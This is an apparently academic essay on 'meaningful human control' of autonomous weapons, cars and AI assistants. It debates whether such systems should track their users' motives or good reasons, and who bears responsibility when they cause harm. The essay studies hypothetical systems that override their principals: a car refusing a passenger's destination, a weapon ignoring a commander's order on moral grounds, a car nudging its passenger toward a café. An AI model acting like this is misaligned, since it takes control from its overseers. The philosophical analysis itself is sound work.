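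Veluwenkamp quotes two clearer definitions. Calvert and colleagues, writing in 2018 about truck convoys, define "reasons" as "any factor that can motivate and explain human behavior". Steven Umbrello, writing in 2020 about smart homes, uses almost the same definition and concludes that a heating system should covary with its users' moral *reasoning*. Veluwenkamp thinks it should covary with their *reasons* instead, because people sometimes reason badly.

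Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, defends the loose usage. If "reasons" is a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values, designers can attend to whichever of these matters for the system they are building. An automated car might take a passenger where he asks to go but ignore his goal of causing a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane. This flexibility is useful but limited. The passenger wants both to reach his destination and to cause the jam, so the designers need a standard other than his motives to decide which wish to serve.

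### Why the addict has an excuse

Veluwenkamp argues for good reasons by pointing to people who act on their motives but still lack control. A drug addict takes a drug because she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one. If responding to reasons meant acting on one's motives, she would be fully responsive to reasons, and so would someone acting under hypnosis. Yet according to theories of responsibility, both are excused. The addict cannot respond to the considerations against taking the drug, such as the friends and the job she could have without it. Those considerations are normative reasons, so "reasons" in these theories must mean normative reasons.

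The tracking condition is justified by the same theories, so Veluwenkamp concludes that it too must require systems to track good reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's wording supports him, since they ask whether an agent would recognise a *sufficient* reason to do otherwise. The woman who would refuse to pay $5 million for a concert ticket but would pay $6 million may easily act on her motives, but she fails their test because she does not recognise a good reason when there is one.

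Someone who favours tracking motives could answer that many addicts long to stop. Their behaviour does not vary with that longing, so they fail to respond even to their own motives, which may be enough to excuse them. But this answer does not cover an addict who has lost all interest in stopping, or a hypnotised person whose only wishes came from the hypnotist. They still seem to lack control, even though they have no motive to resist.

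The argument is less decisive about machines. Veluwenkamp infers that engineers should design systems to respond to normative reasons, but the process that has to respond to reasons includes people as well as the machine. A hammer goes wherever the carpenter swings it, but the carpenter and hammer together can respond to good reasons, because she can stop when she sees that a nail would go through a water pipe. A machine that only carries out someone's intentions may likewise belong to a system that responds to good reasons, if the person can recognise those reasons and intervene in time. Veluwenkamp's inference is stronger for machines that run for long periods without anyone watching, which are the machines that made people worry about control.

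### The commander's unlawful attack

Veluwenkamp's reading is hard to reconcile with the case of the commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that her weapon still meets the tracking condition because it responds to her "(wrong) relevant moral reasons".

If the condition is about motives, their verdict follows easily, because the weapon does what the commander wants for the purpose she has in mind. If it is about good reasons, the verdict seems to be the opposite, because the good reasons counted against the attack and a weapon that tracked them would not have carried it out. The weapon would then not have been under meaningful human control, and a commander who planned a war crime would appear to have an excuse.

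Fischer and Ravizza avoid this result for ordinary wrongdoers by holding that people who ignore good reasons are still to blame if they could have responded to them. Suppose the commander, who knew that the attack was unlawful, would have called it off for a strong enough reason, such as learning that her own troops were beside the target. Then the process that led to the attack was able to respond to reasons, even though she ignored the ones that should have stopped her. As long as that process includes the commander as well as the weapon, someone can hold that tracking concerns good reasons and still blame her.

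This defence fails, however, if tracking is defined by the conditionals that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took from Nozick. These describe what a system *would* do, so a system that could have responded to the reasons but did not fails to meet them. One of them becomes "if the good reasons counted against the attack, the system would not carry it out". The good reasons did count against the attack and the system carried it out, so the conditional is false. Fischer and Ravizza's account allows someone to be in control and still do wrong, but a condition that combines Nozick's conditionals with good reasons does not. Anyone who adopts Veluwenkamp's reading therefore has to weaken the conditionals, perhaps by requiring only that the system *can* respond to good reasons.

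Going back to motives raises another problem. Suppose an enemy drugs the commander so that she believes every villager is a spy. The weapon carries out her orders as exactly as before, so it tracks her motives equally well, but she no longer controls her own decisions. The tracing condition might deal with this case, since she may be unable to understand what her weapon is doing to people. But the tracking condition was supposed to stand in for reasons-responsiveness, which she lost when she was drugged.

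### Driving to the casino

Kozlovski objects to tracking good reasons alone. If a man told his automated car to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, most of us would be glad if the car did not do it. But suppose a gambling addict tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, so it seems that a car that tracked only good reasons would not take him. Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse, and he thinks the difficulty is explaining how this request differs from the one about the flower bed.

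One possible answer is that the reasons for gambling differ from the reasons for driving someone to a casino. A taxi driver may think her passenger is making a terrible decision and still have good reason to take him, because adults are generally entitled to decide where they go. On this view, the passenger's request is itself a reason to make the trip. The flower bed is different because it belongs to the neighbour, and the man's wish to destroy it gives nobody a reason to help him. Someone who thinks systems should track good reasons can therefore give people's wishes a lot of weight without treating them as decisive in every case.

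This answer would be convincing for a reckless man gambling with his own savings, but Kozlovski's passenger is an addict spending money meant for his child. Veluwenkamp argues, drawing on theories of responsibility, that someone with an irresistible desire does not control what he does. If the car simply follows the passenger's motives, it counts as responsive to his reasons under the tracking condition, even though he cannot respond to good reasons himself at that moment. There may still be a strong case for taking him, since it would be alarming if cars diagnosed their passengers and overruled them. But that case concerns what cars should be allowed to do, and it does not show that the gambler is in control.

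Kozlovski mentions a proposal that designers instruct the car not to assess a passenger's choice of destination. The car would then take the gambler to the casino. But the designers would need to justify the instruction, and the obvious justification is that people have good reason to want cars that don't assess their choices.

### If good reasons depend on motives

The dispute assumes that people's motives can differ from their good reasons, but some philosophers tie the two closely together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), an entry on "internal" and "external" reasons, describes several such views. According to the simplest, the Humean theory, someone has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of her desires. Alida could still be wrong about her reasons if she misjudged the weather, since an umbrella would not serve her desire to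 stay dry on a dry day. But if the commander has no desire that sparing civilians would serve, she has no reason to spare them, and her weapon does not fail to track any of *her* reasons when it kills them.

Many philosophers find it hard to accept the Humean claim that a person has a reason only if one of her desires supports it. They want to say that some acts, such as ordering a genocide, are wrong for anyone, whatever that person desires. They also think that an act is wrong for someone only if she has a reason not to do it. Together these claims imply that a person can have a reason that none of her desires supports. Veluwenkamp similarly says that a villain surely has a reason to reform even if he has no wish to.

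Other versions of the view appeal to motives people would have in better conditions. Michael Smith thinks that if everyone had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires, they would all have the same desires. Richard Joyce replies that the result would depend on the desires they started with. Bernard Williams asks only what a person could be moved to do by deliberating soundly from the motivations he already has. Even this test separates good reasons from motives in the gambler's case. If he loves his child, sound deliberation could lead him to turn round, so he has a reason to go home even though his strongest present desire is to gamble.

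A tracking theorist who accepts one of these versions should want systems to respond to the motives people would have under the better conditions, rather than to their actual motives. Veluwenkamp's case against tracking actual motives would then still hold. He allows that someone could instead accept that villains may have no reason to reform. In that case, he thinks he has at least shown that the theory of control depends on an assumption about reasons.

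### The price of choosing

Tracking motives is more practical, because people can say what they want and designers can often find out by watching them. But Veluwenkamp points out that anyone who chooses this aim can no longer appeal to the theories of responsibility that made the tracking condition plausible. They would need another account of why a system that follows someone's motives is under the kind of control that makes that person responsible. They could argue that people are usually responsible for what they do with tools that work as intended, but a sane adult with a hammer is responsible because they can respond to good reasons.

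Tracking good reasons keeps the link with responsibility, but someone has to decide what the good reasons are. If carmakers decide, their moral opinions will govern other people's journeys. Nor can any system respond to every relevant fact. In an example from Judith Thomson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person comes home and flips a light switch, which by a freak coincidence badly burns a neighbour. The danger to the neighbour was a strong reason not to flip the switch, but nobody could have known about it, and it would be odd to say the person lacked control of her hand.

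Designers could avoid this problem by having systems respond to apparent reasons, which are roughly the considerations that would count in favour of an act if people's beliefs were true. A commander who bombs a house because of a careful but mistaken report that it is an empty arms store has an apparent reason for the attack, but one who bombs it because she enjoys killing does not. The tracking condition already requires a system to keep its users' beliefs in line with the facts, and the better the system does this, the less often apparent reasons will differ from good ones.

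Apparent reasons still belong to someone, because they depend on what that person believes, but it is less clear that good reasons belong to anyone in particular. The presence of children at a target seems to give the commander, the programmer and the legislator the same reason not to attack, so a weapon that does not fire may be tracking the reasons of all three.

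## If the system tracks good reasons, does that show which human is responsible?

When several people share the good reasons that a system tracks, it is hard to use tracking to identify the particular human who is responsible for the system. Veluwenkamp bases a second argument on this difficulty, concluding that the theory of meaningful human control, as its defenders first presented it, conflicts with any moral theory on which all good reasons are the same for everyone.

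### His mother, or anyone's mother

An agent-neutral reason applies to everyone, while an agent-relative reason refers essentially to the person who has it. In Veluwenkamp's example, a man has a reason to drive to see his mother. If the reason is that she is *his* mother, it is agent-relative, and his neighbour does not share it. If the reason is that the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, it is agent-neutral, and he would have an equally strong reason to visit somebody else if that produced as much happiness.

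Thomas Nagel, who introduced the distinction in 1970, put it more formally. In his version, a reason has the form "person *p* has a reason to do whatever has feature R". The reason is agent-relative if the description of R includes *p*, as in "is a visit to *p*'s mother", and agent-neutral if it doesn't, as in "makes people happier".

Classical utilitarians, who think that people should do whatever maximises happiness, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Deontologists, who think that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, usually accept agent-relative reasons as well. A deontologist may say that I have a reason not to steal even if my theft would prevent several thefts by others. That reason is agent-relative because it concerns my stealing rather than the total amount of stealing in the world.

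### One car, one operator, one designer

Veluwenkamp's argument has three premises:

1. The theory of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in assigning that responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this role.

He infers that the theory is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral. The second and third premises are enough for this conclusion, and the first explains why anyone would accept the second.

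An example shows why he believes the third premise. An automated car has one operator and one designer, and we assume that utilitarianism is true. A cyclist wobbles into the road ahead, and the danger to him gives the operator and the designer the same reason to want the car to slow down. If we wanted to know whose *motives* the car follows, we could imagine changing one person's motives while keeping the other's fixed, for example by asking whether the car would speed up if only the operator were in a hurry. We cannot do this with agent-neutral reasons, because any change that removes the reason for one person removes it for the other. A car that tracks all the operator's good reasons therefore tracks all the designer's too, and a car that fails to respond to the cyclist fails to track a reason they both have. If it hits him, the tracking condition gives us no ground for holding one of them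 responsible rather than the other.

We might still distinguish the operator's responsibility from the designer's by what each could have done about the danger. She could have braked, and he could have fitted a better camera a year earlier. Utilitarians know that one aim can require different acts from people in different positions. This may well be the right way to divide responsibility, but it depends on each person's opportunities, which we could assess without asking whose reasons the car tracks.

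Agent-relative reasons would not help much either. When the car takes the operator to her mother, it tracks a reason that only she has. If it hits the cyclist on the way, it doesn't follow that she is responsible for the collision, since the reason only identifies whose trip it was. Nearly everybody shares the reasons that matter most in an accident, such as the safety of other people on the road. Veluwenkamp notes that even some deontologists think many reasons are agent-neutral. His conclusion seems too modest, because tracking good reasons would often fail to identify the responsible person even if utilitarianism were false.

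### Whether someone is responsible, and whether we can tell who

The first premise comes from the worry behind calls for meaningful human control. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who could be held responsible for a war crime committed by a robot. He considered the designers and programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and found each option unattractive. Since a just war requires that we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that armies should not use such robots.

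Veluwenkamp separates the question of whether the appropriate person is responsible at all from the question of whether we can know who that person is. For example, one engineer out of hundreds may be responsible for a fatal fault even though nobody can find out which one, either because so many people worked on the system or because nobody can see how its learned software reaches its decisions.

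He thinks the theory must answer both questions. On one possible account, a weapon is under meaningful human control if and only if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. If the weapon killed someone unjustly, this account would not help us find the person responsible. It also does badly on the first question, since a weapon could minimise casualties without any human understanding or directing it.

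It may also be too much to ask a theory of control to identify the responsible person. A definition of murder states what someone must have done to count as a murderer, and detectives find out who did it. A theory of control could likewise supply a test for investigators to apply to each candidate. If the first premise requires only such a test, it is hard to reject, but the tracking condition alone still doesn't meet the requirement because it gives the same result for the operator and the designer.

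### Did tracking ever have this task?

The second premise is doubtful as a description of the 2018 paper. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that their definition "does not specify who are the agents whose reasons should be tracked", except that they must be human. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a later statement of the theory, requires a system to track the reasons of its "designated controller(s)", so someone must already have chosen the controllers.

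Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the tracing condition to determine who is responsible. It requires someone who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. In one of their examples, an airliner's collision-avoidance system swerves automatically when another plane comes too close, which may leave the pilot unable to prevent a crash. If she could have checked the system before the flight and did not, her responsibility traces back to that omission. If she was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to the engineers or inspectors she relied on. They also explain the responsibility gap between programmers and commanders by saying that "no agent satisfies the tracing condition".

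In their account, tracking still matters to responsibility because a system that fails the condition lacks the kind of rational control that responsibility depends on. The "important role" in the second premise could therefore mean either that nobody is responsible without tracking or that tracking shows *who* is responsible. The 2018 paper gives tracking the first role, which it can play even when the reasons are agent-neutral. Perhaps nobody controls a car unless it responds to cyclists, even though everybody has a reason to want cyclists safe. Veluwenkamp's argument works only against people who gave tracking the second role.

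Some tracking theorists have thought that it does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that identifying whose reasons a system follows lets us determine "which agents, and to what extent, are or could be in control", though strictly this is a claim about control. When they discuss the fatal Tesla crash, they connect responsibility gaps with how the driver and the manufacturer divided knowledge and a sense of responsibility, which falls under the tracing condition. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) are more explicit in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*. They say that if the tracking condition holds, an engineer who developed the software or a policymaker who regulated it may count as exercising control, and therefore as "(partially) responsible" for what the system does.

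Elsewhere in the same paper, they require the people whose reasons a system tracks to meet the tracing condition as well. On this version, tracking identifies candidates for responsibility and tracing narrows them down. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, also expect the two conditions together to "allow the identification of responsible humans" when a robot makes a bad moral decision. But if all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking makes everyone a candidate, and only tracing can rule anyone out. Verhagen and colleagues' proposal depends less on tracking, because their robot hands morally sensitive decisions to a human operator, whom we can identify as the person who decided.

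Veluwenkamp also quotes *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018), which says that drivers are "fully responsible for what the vehicle does" to the extent that it responds to their intentions. That sentence describes ordinary operational control, which the paper contrasts with meaningful human control, so the paper's main example supports him better. In it, John drives the first truck in an automated convoy from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. The trucks behind follow at intervals of 0.3 seconds, so their drivers see little except the truck in front. John has had bad experiences with the signposted exit and secretly decides to drive past it. A few of the other drivers grab the wheel in time to leave the motorway. The rest end up stuck in a provincial town, and their boss fires everyone who arrives late.

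Calvert and colleagues think the boss may have treated the following drivers unfairly. The trucks that missed the exit were following John's plan, not those of the people sitting in them. John also understood how the convoy worked and knew he would have to answer for his decision. They conclude that only he was in meaningful control. In their view, even the drivers who got off in time lacked such control and were lucky that a quick turn of the wheel was enough.

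Tracking helps to tell the drivers apart here because John's plan differed from the other drivers', and a plan is a motive. But if the exit was the right way to the port, everyone in the convoy, including John, had a good reason to take it, and the trucks that drove past failed to track that reason for any of them. So if we replace motives with good reasons, we lose Calvert and colleagues' explanation of why John is more responsible than the people behind him.

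### Three ways out

Veluwenkamp offers defenders of the theory three ways to avoid the conflict. One is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, and he observes that many people in the debate already write as if they did. But defenders would then have to reject classical utilitarianism and many other forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. That is a serious drawback in a standard that engineers with different moral views are supposed to share. The denial also might not solve the problem, because many of the reasons that matter in accidents are common to everyone.

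They can instead let systems track motives. John's desire to avoid the exit belongs to him, so tracking can again distinguish him from the other drivers. Veluwenkamp calls motives agent-relative "by definition", which stretches the term, since a utilitarian's desire that people be happy does not refer to the utilitarian. But Veluwenkamp's argument only needs each desire to belong to somebody. The theory could then no longer draw support from theories of individual responsibility, a drawback he set out in his case for good reasons.

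He prefers a third option, which is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility. The tracking condition would then require only that a system respond to the relevant good reasons and facts, and tracing would be "the sole determinant of responsibility". With the car, we would ask whether the operator and the designer each understood what the car could do and what others might justly blame them for. If the designer knew that the camera missed cyclists at dusk, and the operator couldn't have known, we would hold the designer responsible. This seems right, and we can reach that conclusion without deciding whose reason the cyclist's safety was.

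The third way also has drawbacks. Veluwenkamp grants that connecting people with a system's actions through their reasons was attractive because this required no direct causal link. His proposal gives up that advantage. It also makes tracking look less like a condition for control and more like a demand that machines behave well, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that a system can be under control and still pursue bad goals.

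Tracing also does not always lead to one person. Kozlovski describes the aftermath of a 2018 crash in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The candidates for responsibility included the car's designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who had allowed such cars on the road, and Uber. He points out that declaring the test driver responsible is not enough to satisfy the tracing condition, because the driver would also need suitable training and a real ability to act on that responsibility. Several of the candidates might meet these requirements, or none might. The condition requires at least one such person but includes no rule for dividing responsibility among several.

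### Reasons that come with a job

Baum and colleagues try to preserve the link between tracking and responsibility by appealing to people's roles. The research leader whose AI secretary handles her mail supervises particular students, works with particular collaborators and belongs to an institution with confidentiality rules. Following the philosopher Michael Hardimon, Baum and colleagues hold that such positions give her obligations that she did not individually agree to in a contract. A colleague has no duty to find time for her students, so when the secretary keeps an hour free for one of them, it tracks her reason rather than the colleague's.

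They allow that the underlying justification may be agent-neutral, since perhaps everyone has a reason to keep unpublished research confidential. But this reason is in the secretary's instructions because of her position in the institution, so they call the reasons in the agenda "agent-relative by construction".

In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, a secretary forwards unpublished manuscripts half a dozen times, each time to a researcher who asked and had a plausible use for the work. Each decision is defensible, but together they circulate confidential work too widely to meet her own standard of confidentiality, which may be stricter than her institution's. Baum and colleagues think a collaborator whose work has got out can demand an explanation from her, even if she took every reasonable precaution, because protecting the work was part of her role. They call this "strict moral answerability"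 and distinguish it from blame, which she may escape if she has a good justification or excuse. Kozlovski makes a similar distinction using the example of Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects a job applicant. An investigating panel can ask Herbert to justify the decision because he made it, and decide afterwards whether he deserves blame.

A utilitarian can resist the claim that the reasons are the research leader's. On this view, her position only makes her well placed to help her students, and if her colleague could help them just as well, he would have an equally strong reason to. The fact that an agent-neutral reason entered the agenda through her job shows that the agenda is hers, but not that the reason is. So Baum and colleagues must either hold that roles create agent-relative reasons, which is Veluwenkamp's first way out, or accept that her job of writing and reviewing the agenda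 is what singles her out.

The second option fits the rest of their account well. If the secretary doesn't follow a good agenda because the software is defective, it fails to track her reasons, but someone still has to answer for the harm. Baum and colleagues then look to the company that supplied it, whose job was to provide a system that could follow an agenda. They add that she and the company can each be fully answerable for the same harm, since one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's. Tracking helps to show whether the fault lay in the agenda or in the software, but we learn who wrote the agenda and who supplied the software from their roles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already said that responsibility depends partly on a person's "normative position" in a recognised system of duties.

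Baum and colleagues concede that their reply covers only "cases in which there is a role-indexed principal", meaning a person who delegates work to the system and whose role supplies the reasons it tracks. Even then, some harms may fall outside the role. Suppose a stranger's medical letter reaches the research leader by mistake and the secretary sends it to a mailing list. Anyone would have a reason not to do that, whatever their job. If the research leader's role did not include guarding against it, the reply does not show that she must answer for it, even though she put the secretary in charge of her mail.

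The concession matters more for weapons and vehicles. Baum and colleagues leave out systems that several people oversee together, groups of AI agents that negotiate with one another, and cases in which an institution rather than a person is in charge. John's convoy involves several drivers, a haulage company and a manufacturer, and an army's weapon involves commanders, programmers and a defence ministry. Each has a role that may give them reasons about the same turn or shot, so pointing to a role does not settle which of them must answer for it. Baum and colleagues suggest that extending their account to such cases would require several linked agendas and more than one layer of inspection, but they do not develop this extension.

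## Can a system track human reasons while no human controls it?

People who disagree about whose reasons a system tracks assume that the system is under human control to the extent that it tracks someone's reasons. But if tracking is only a fit between what a system does and what people have reason to want, that fit might exist even if nobody brought it about and nobody could change it.

In 2023 the philosopher Scott Robbins came close to this objection while distinguishing possible meanings of "meaningful human control". "Human" can describe either who is in control or what kind of control it is. Chess commentators use the second sense when they contrast human moves with "engine moves", the brilliant and unexpected moves typical of a computer. Robbins reads the tracking condition as requiring human-like control, in which the system itself decides in line with human moral reasons. He points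 out that a system could do this with no human involved in any aspect of a particular decision. He connects the idea with machine ethics, the attempt to give machines a capacity for moral reasoning, and doubts that control by a machine is either possible or desirable.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reject this reading, because they want the system to follow reasons that people actually have. Robbins's point about particular decisions is also weaker than the full objection. Traffic engineers control a city's traffic lights even though nobody decides when each light turns red. To show that tracking can occur without control, we need a case in which no human influence explains why the system's behaviour fits the reasons.

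### Two weapons and four situations

Suppose a commander has two weapons trained on a building that enemy soldiers use. One has a radio but no sensors, and it fires or holds as she orders. The other has a camera that reliably detects children, and it fires unless there are children in the building. It has no radio, so she can't give it orders. It was there when she took up her post, and she had no part in choosing its rule. Assume that she always orders what she wants, and that only the presence of children would make a strike wrong.

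| Children in the building | What the commander wants | Weapon with a radio | Weapon with a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Strike | Fires | Fires |
| Present | Hold | Holds | Holds |
| Absent | Hold | Holds | Fires |
| Present | Strike | Fires | Holds |

As long as the commander is humane and well informed, she wants to strike only when no children are present. Only the situations in the top two rows then occur, so we could not distinguish the weapons by looking at a record of a thousand missions.

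The two weapons behave differently when her wishes change but the building does not. Suppose she loses faith in the war and wants the shooting to stop. The weapon with the radio doesn't fire, but the one with the camera still fires at the soldiers. Or suppose her brother is killed and she wants revenge on whoever is inside. The weapon with the radio fires at the children, and the one with the camera doesn't. She controls the weapon with the radio in all four situations, including the one in which she does something terrible with it, but she never controls the weapon with the camera, even when it does exactly what she wants.

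### Common causes

Whether the weapon with the camera tracks her wishes depends on how we read the subjunctive conditionals that define tracking. Here they require that the weapon would fire if she wanted a strike and would not fire if she did not. A weapon that fires every day at noon may happen to fire just when she wants it to, but it does not meet these conditions, because it would have fired whatever she wanted.

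The camera is a harder case because its behaviour and the commander's wishes have a common cause. The absence of children leads her to want the strike and also leads the weapon to fire. Whether it is true that the weapon would not have fired if she had not wanted it to depends on what else we imagine being different. She is a humane commander who would have held back only because of children, so it is natural to suppose that there would have been children in the building and the weapon would not have fired, which makes the conditional true. Philosophers call this reasoning "backtracking" because it works back from the imagined change to whatever would have led to it. But we could also imagine that only her mind changed and the building was still empty. The weapon would then have fired, and the conditional is false.

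There is a good case for allowing backtracking in a theory of knowledge. If a barometer falls, you can know that a storm is coming, although the storm does not make the barometer fall. Low pressure causes both. To count this as tracking, we have to accept that the barometer would not have fallen if no storm had been coming, which is a backtracking conditional. A common cause is therefore often enough for knowledge, but it is not enough for control, since neither the barometer nor the storm controls the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their conditionals from a theory of knowledge, and their definition doesn't specify whether backtracking is allowed. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which turns the theory into advice for engineers, says that control is meaningful when a system's performance "co-varies" with people's reasons. Taken literally, this condition holds for the weapon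 with the camera as long as the commander stays humane.

A defender of the condition can rule out backtracking by requiring the system's behaviour to *causally depend* on the person's reasons. The behaviour must be such that it would change if her reasons changed and nothing else changed except as a result. The weapon with the radio passes this test, and the one with the camera fails it. This requirement improves the condition and is probably what most tracking theorists had in mind.

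Causal dependence is still not enough for control. Suppose an enemy officer is listening to the commander's radio and moves his men whenever she decides to strike. His conduct depends on her decisions, but she does not control him. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), whoever is in control has their own goals and achieves them through a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The commander doesn't know that the officer is listening, so she can't use his reactions to achieve her own goals. If she found out and broadcast false orders, she would gain a little control over him.

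### If the reasons are facts

Ruling out backtracking helps only if the commander's reasons are something in her mind. Veluwenkamp argues that a system has to track good reasons, which he takes to be facts. On his view, the reason against a strike in the example is the presence of children. If we change that and nothing else, the weapon with the camera changes its behaviour, so it passes even the stricter test. It does what the good reasons support in all four situations, whereas the weapon with the radio fails when the commander wants revenge. Yet the weapon with the camera depends on the building and on nothing in the commander, so it would track the reasons just as well if she resigned or had never existed.

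Perhaps whoever gave the weapon its rule controls it, but the example also works without that person. Engineers might have trained the weapon for some other purpose, and it might have come to spare children through a quirk of the training that nobody intended or noticed. The conditionals concern only what the weapon would do in other situations while it works in the same way, so they can be true even if it came to work that way by luck. A system could therefore track good reasons very reliably even though no human ever meant it to.

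*On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives a more peaceful example, describing several ways a car might respond to its passenger. Under "aligned" control, the car works out that someone is probably looking for a toilet and pulls over at the first rest stop. Under "delegated" control, the car does not wait for a command, and stops at the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout. If he would, the car has responded to a good reason that applies to him, but it would be odd to say that he controls the car, especially if he wanted to go somewhere else.

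Someone who favours tracking good reasons could reply that a person's wishes and orders are facts too. If the commander has authority over the weapon, her order to hold is a good reason not to fire, and a weapon that cannot receive the order fails to track one of the reasons it should. This is a good reply, and it implies that a system tracking *all* the good reasons would have to respond to the people entitled to direct it.

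But the link it restores is weak, and exists only when someone has given an order. A system that treats her order as one reason among others will obey only when it judges that the order outweighs the rest. Otherwise it will go ahead despite the order, as a conscientious soldier might disobey an unlawful command. That may be admirable in a soldier, but the commander then controls the system only as far as its moral judgement allows.

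Baum and colleagues agree with Veluwenkamp that the AI secretary in their example must track normative reasons, but the example avoids the difficulty. The research leader has control because she can write and revise the secretary's agenda. If the secretary had worked out the same norms by itself and followed them regardless of what she wrote, it would track the same reasons without her control.

### When the system supplies the reasons

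Covariation is symmetrical, so it doesn't show which of two things depends on the other. The mercury in a thermometer depends on the temperature of the room, and warming the bulb with your thumb does not heat the room, but the room's temperature covaries with the mercury just as the mercury covaries with it. A system's behaviour could therefore covary with people's reasons because the *system* had shaped those reasons.

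Robbins worries that people will adapt to machines. Pupils might force themselves to smile in class so that software counts them as engaged, and writers might simplify their prose to suit a program that grades it. If they came to value what the program rewards, its marks would match their values.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, describes a military version. Armies collect more intelligence than anyone can read, and use software to sift it and recommend decisions. People tend to trust a machine's recommendation and look for evidence that confirms it. Because they hear the recommendation first, it also influences their later thinking. Wood calls a system "will-offloading" when people defer to it instead of making up their own minds. He adds this can happen even when a human makes every final choice, though he thinks better design and training can prevent it.

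Suppose an intelligence officer has come to want every strike that the software proposes, and no strike goes ahead without his approval. The strikes match his wishes and causally depend on them, since there would be no strike if he refused. This case therefore passes the stricter test, which requires only that the strike depend on the officer's wish, regardless of where the wish came from.

Tracking good reasons gives some protection here. If the software persuades the officer to want a strike that would kill children, it fails to track the good reasons, even if he sincerely wants the strike. But the protection disappears where people's wishes create good reasons, as they often do when someone chooses where to go. For example, a car might play advertisements for a café until its passenger longs for a coffee, and then take him there. His wish is now a good reason to drive to the café, even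 though the car produced it.

### Does tracing exclude these cases?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require tracing, and they compare systems that fail this condition to people who act under brainwashing or subliminal persuasion. Such people's behaviour responds to *someone's* reasons, but not to their own. The comparison seems to fit the officer who has surrendered his judgement to the software.

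The officer could still meet both requirements of the tracing condition, because they concern only what someone understands. He might have attended a course on how such software influences people, and know that the public will blame him for a bad strike. He could still want whatever the software proposes, just as people who understand how advertising works still buy things because of it.

Understanding doesn't help with the weapon that has a camera either. Suppose the army gives the commander a complete manual for it and tells her that she will answer for what it does. She understands the weapon thoroughly but still cannot stop it. One could reply that the tracing condition is not met after all, because it would not be *legitimate* to blame her for what she could not prevent. That seems right, but only because we already accept that fair blame requires control, and the theory was supposed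 to explain what that control is.

The 2018 paper contains a better answer outside its formal definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent unwanted outcomes. If this ability to act were part of the condition, the commander and her manual would no longer satisfy it. A later paper, *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, moves in this direction. It describes a scoring table for tracing with four entries: operational control, human involvement, understanding of the system, and awareness of one's own responsibility. For each entry, assessors take the highest score that any person achieves, and the final result can be no higher than the lowest of these four scores. A system that nobody can influence would therefore get a poor result, even if everyone understood it. That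 result is right, but only because the table adds requirements about influence that neither of the 2018 definitions states.

The same paper leaves open whether the people who satisfy the tracing condition are the ones whose reasons the system tracks. An engineer might understand the weapon with the camera and accept responsibility for it, while the weapon happens to fit the commander's reasons. The weapon would then meet both conditions, but neither person's reasons would explain what it does.

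### Control as coordination

Tracking theorists can also deny that control has to be causal. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts its own theory with engineers' theories of control, which concern the causal relation between controller and machine. Its theory bases control "not –just, or mainly–" on causation but on "a more abstract coordination". Control then depends on how far the system's behaviour is aligned with its controllers' reasons and able to covary with them. The authors want to count people as controllers even if they never operate the machine, and they observe that a fully autonomous machine by definition needs no operator.

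They are right that control can be indirect. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, compares a driver who turns the steering wheel with a passenger who tells a chauffeur where to go. Both control the car's direction, the passenger less directly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives the example of a delivery company that does not supervise its drivers' every move but still meets its goal of delivering parcels on time. A legislature also controls traffic indirectly when it lowers a speed limit.

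All these controllers still influence what happens. The chauffeur would have gone somewhere else if the passenger had asked, and drivers slow down because of the new limit. If coordination without influence were enough for control, two accurate clocks would control each other, since they always agree. The reply shows that control needs no *direct* causal link, but the weapon with the camera has no causal link to the commander at all.

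The paper's wording suggests that its authors want such a link. They describe control as "influence over a system" and want a reliable connection between human controllers and machines. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) states the requirement more openly. It accepts that tracking may not involve direct human action, but says the system's behaviour must still stem from human intervention. It also says the purpose of tracking is to uncover the human will behind the system, such as that of designers or legislators. The requirement is sensible, but it goes beyond the idea that behaviour and reasons vary together.

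The commander agrees with the strike, but her deliberation plays no part in producing it. The process that leads to the strike runs from the building through the camera to the gun. Frank's case is different because his own deliberation produces his banjo playing, and he plays freely although the demon would not have let him stop. A compatibilist might argue from Frank's case that the commander doesn't need the power to stop the weapon either, and that the objection therefore asks too much of her. That argument overlooks the difference in what actually produces the playing and the strike.

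### Deciding the limits in advance

Wood argues that humans can control weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch, but he thinks the tracking condition is mistaken. His counterexample is a thermostat that senses how warm he feels and adjusts his office to suit him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, even though a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes cold dangerous. Wood has a moral reason to keep the room warm, but he has forgotten it, and the thermostat does not track it. He thinks he still controls the thermostat and the failure is his own, even if he can change the settings only early in the morning.

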